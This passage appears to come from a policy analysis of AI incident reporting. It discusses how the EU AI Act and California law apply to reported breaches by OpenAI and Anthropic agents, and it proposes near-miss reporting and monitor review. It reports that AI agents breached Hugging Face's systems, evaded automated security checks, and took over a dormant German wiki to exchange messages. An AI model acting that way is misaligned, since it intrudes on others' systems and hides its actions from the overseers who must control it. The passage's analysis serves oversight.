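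As of 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies, but people familiar with the matter expected proceedings to begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these events. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was only for internal research. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Act's exemption for pre-release testing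 probably excludes the breach from its reporting rules.

The exemption may not cover every case. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face breach, and only one of the three Anthropic models was an internal research model. According to Stanciuc, the Commission might also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption does apply, companies could avoid reporting the tests in which models are least familiar and safeguards are weakest.

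OpenAI has filed an incident report about a separate event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline.

California's law is also hard to apply here. The breaches caused no physical injury, so the only provision likely to apply is the one covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had evaded automated security checks. But the law excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is designed to elicit deception of the company running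 it.

### Why companies might not report

A company that reports a near-miss gives regulators and possible claimants evidence that it knew about a danger. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed actual breaches and may now face investigations. Another company could conclude that not searching its old test records is safer, particularly if the search is likely to find only an event that hurt nobody. Companies can also discourage their own staff from reporting. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), a record of workshops on AI risk, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warns that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them not to report.

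One remedy is to treat near-misses separately from harms. A body without enforcement powers could receive reports of near-misses, as NASA does for American aviation, and regulators could agree not to use a prompt and honest report against the company that sent it. This protection would not cover harm, recklessness or concealment. Otherwise a company could break into someone's systems, report it and escape the consequences.

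Commercial secrecy is harder to handle because an AI developer's inputs may reveal how it trains or tests its models, and its logs may contain a customer's data. Published details can also help attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted record but held back others to protect the organisations affected. A reasonable compromise is to give the full record to a trusted investigator and publish a summary of which safeguards failed. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, but it would still choose what to publish.

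Too many trivial events can also overwhelm a reporting system. Suppose doctors reject 4,000 of an AI tool's recommendations in a year. At 15 minutes each, full records would take 1,000 hours. If only 1 in 50 could have caused serious harm and had at most one safeguard left to prevent it, the hospital could write full records for those 80 in about 20 hours. Software could log the rest automatically, and someone could check a random sample for patterns.

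False alarms are a similar problem when software searches for near-misses. The six runs that Anthropic found were about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the others would produce 141 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 25 would be real. Reviewers may then dismiss alarms too readily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes rejected correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. A second reviewer should therefore re-examine some dismissed alarms without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

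### Faults shared by many customers

Suppose 200 hospitals each use the same dosing tool 10,000 times a year, and one use in 20,000 leads to the same dangerous recommendation. The error will occur at each hospital about once every two years. If staff report 10% of these events, a single hospital will wait 20 years on average for its first report. Together, the hospitals will produce about ten reports a year, enough for someone to notice a pattern.

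This works only if the reports go to the same place and describe the model version in the same way. The supplier is well placed to collect them and warn every customer, but it has a reason to play down the problem, so an independent body should receive them too. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend shared incident repositories and near-miss channels that take little effort to use. Sometimes the shared weakness lies with another supplier. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved the test environment of one outside evaluator, so its other clients would have had good reason to check their own tests.

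AI developers could also alert one another when they find a weakness that others may share, and some evidence suggests that such alerts can work quickly. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public disclosure and had identified all three incidents by the following day. If OpenAI had shared what its team saw in late May, Anthropic might have found its April incidents about eight weeks sooner and prevented any later ones. But an agreement to share only serious incidents would probably not have produced that alert, because in May nobody outside OpenAI was known to have been harmed and OpenAI's leaders had not recognised the danger. To help that early, an agreement would also have to cover near-misses and set a reporting deadline counted from the day any staff member first sees one.
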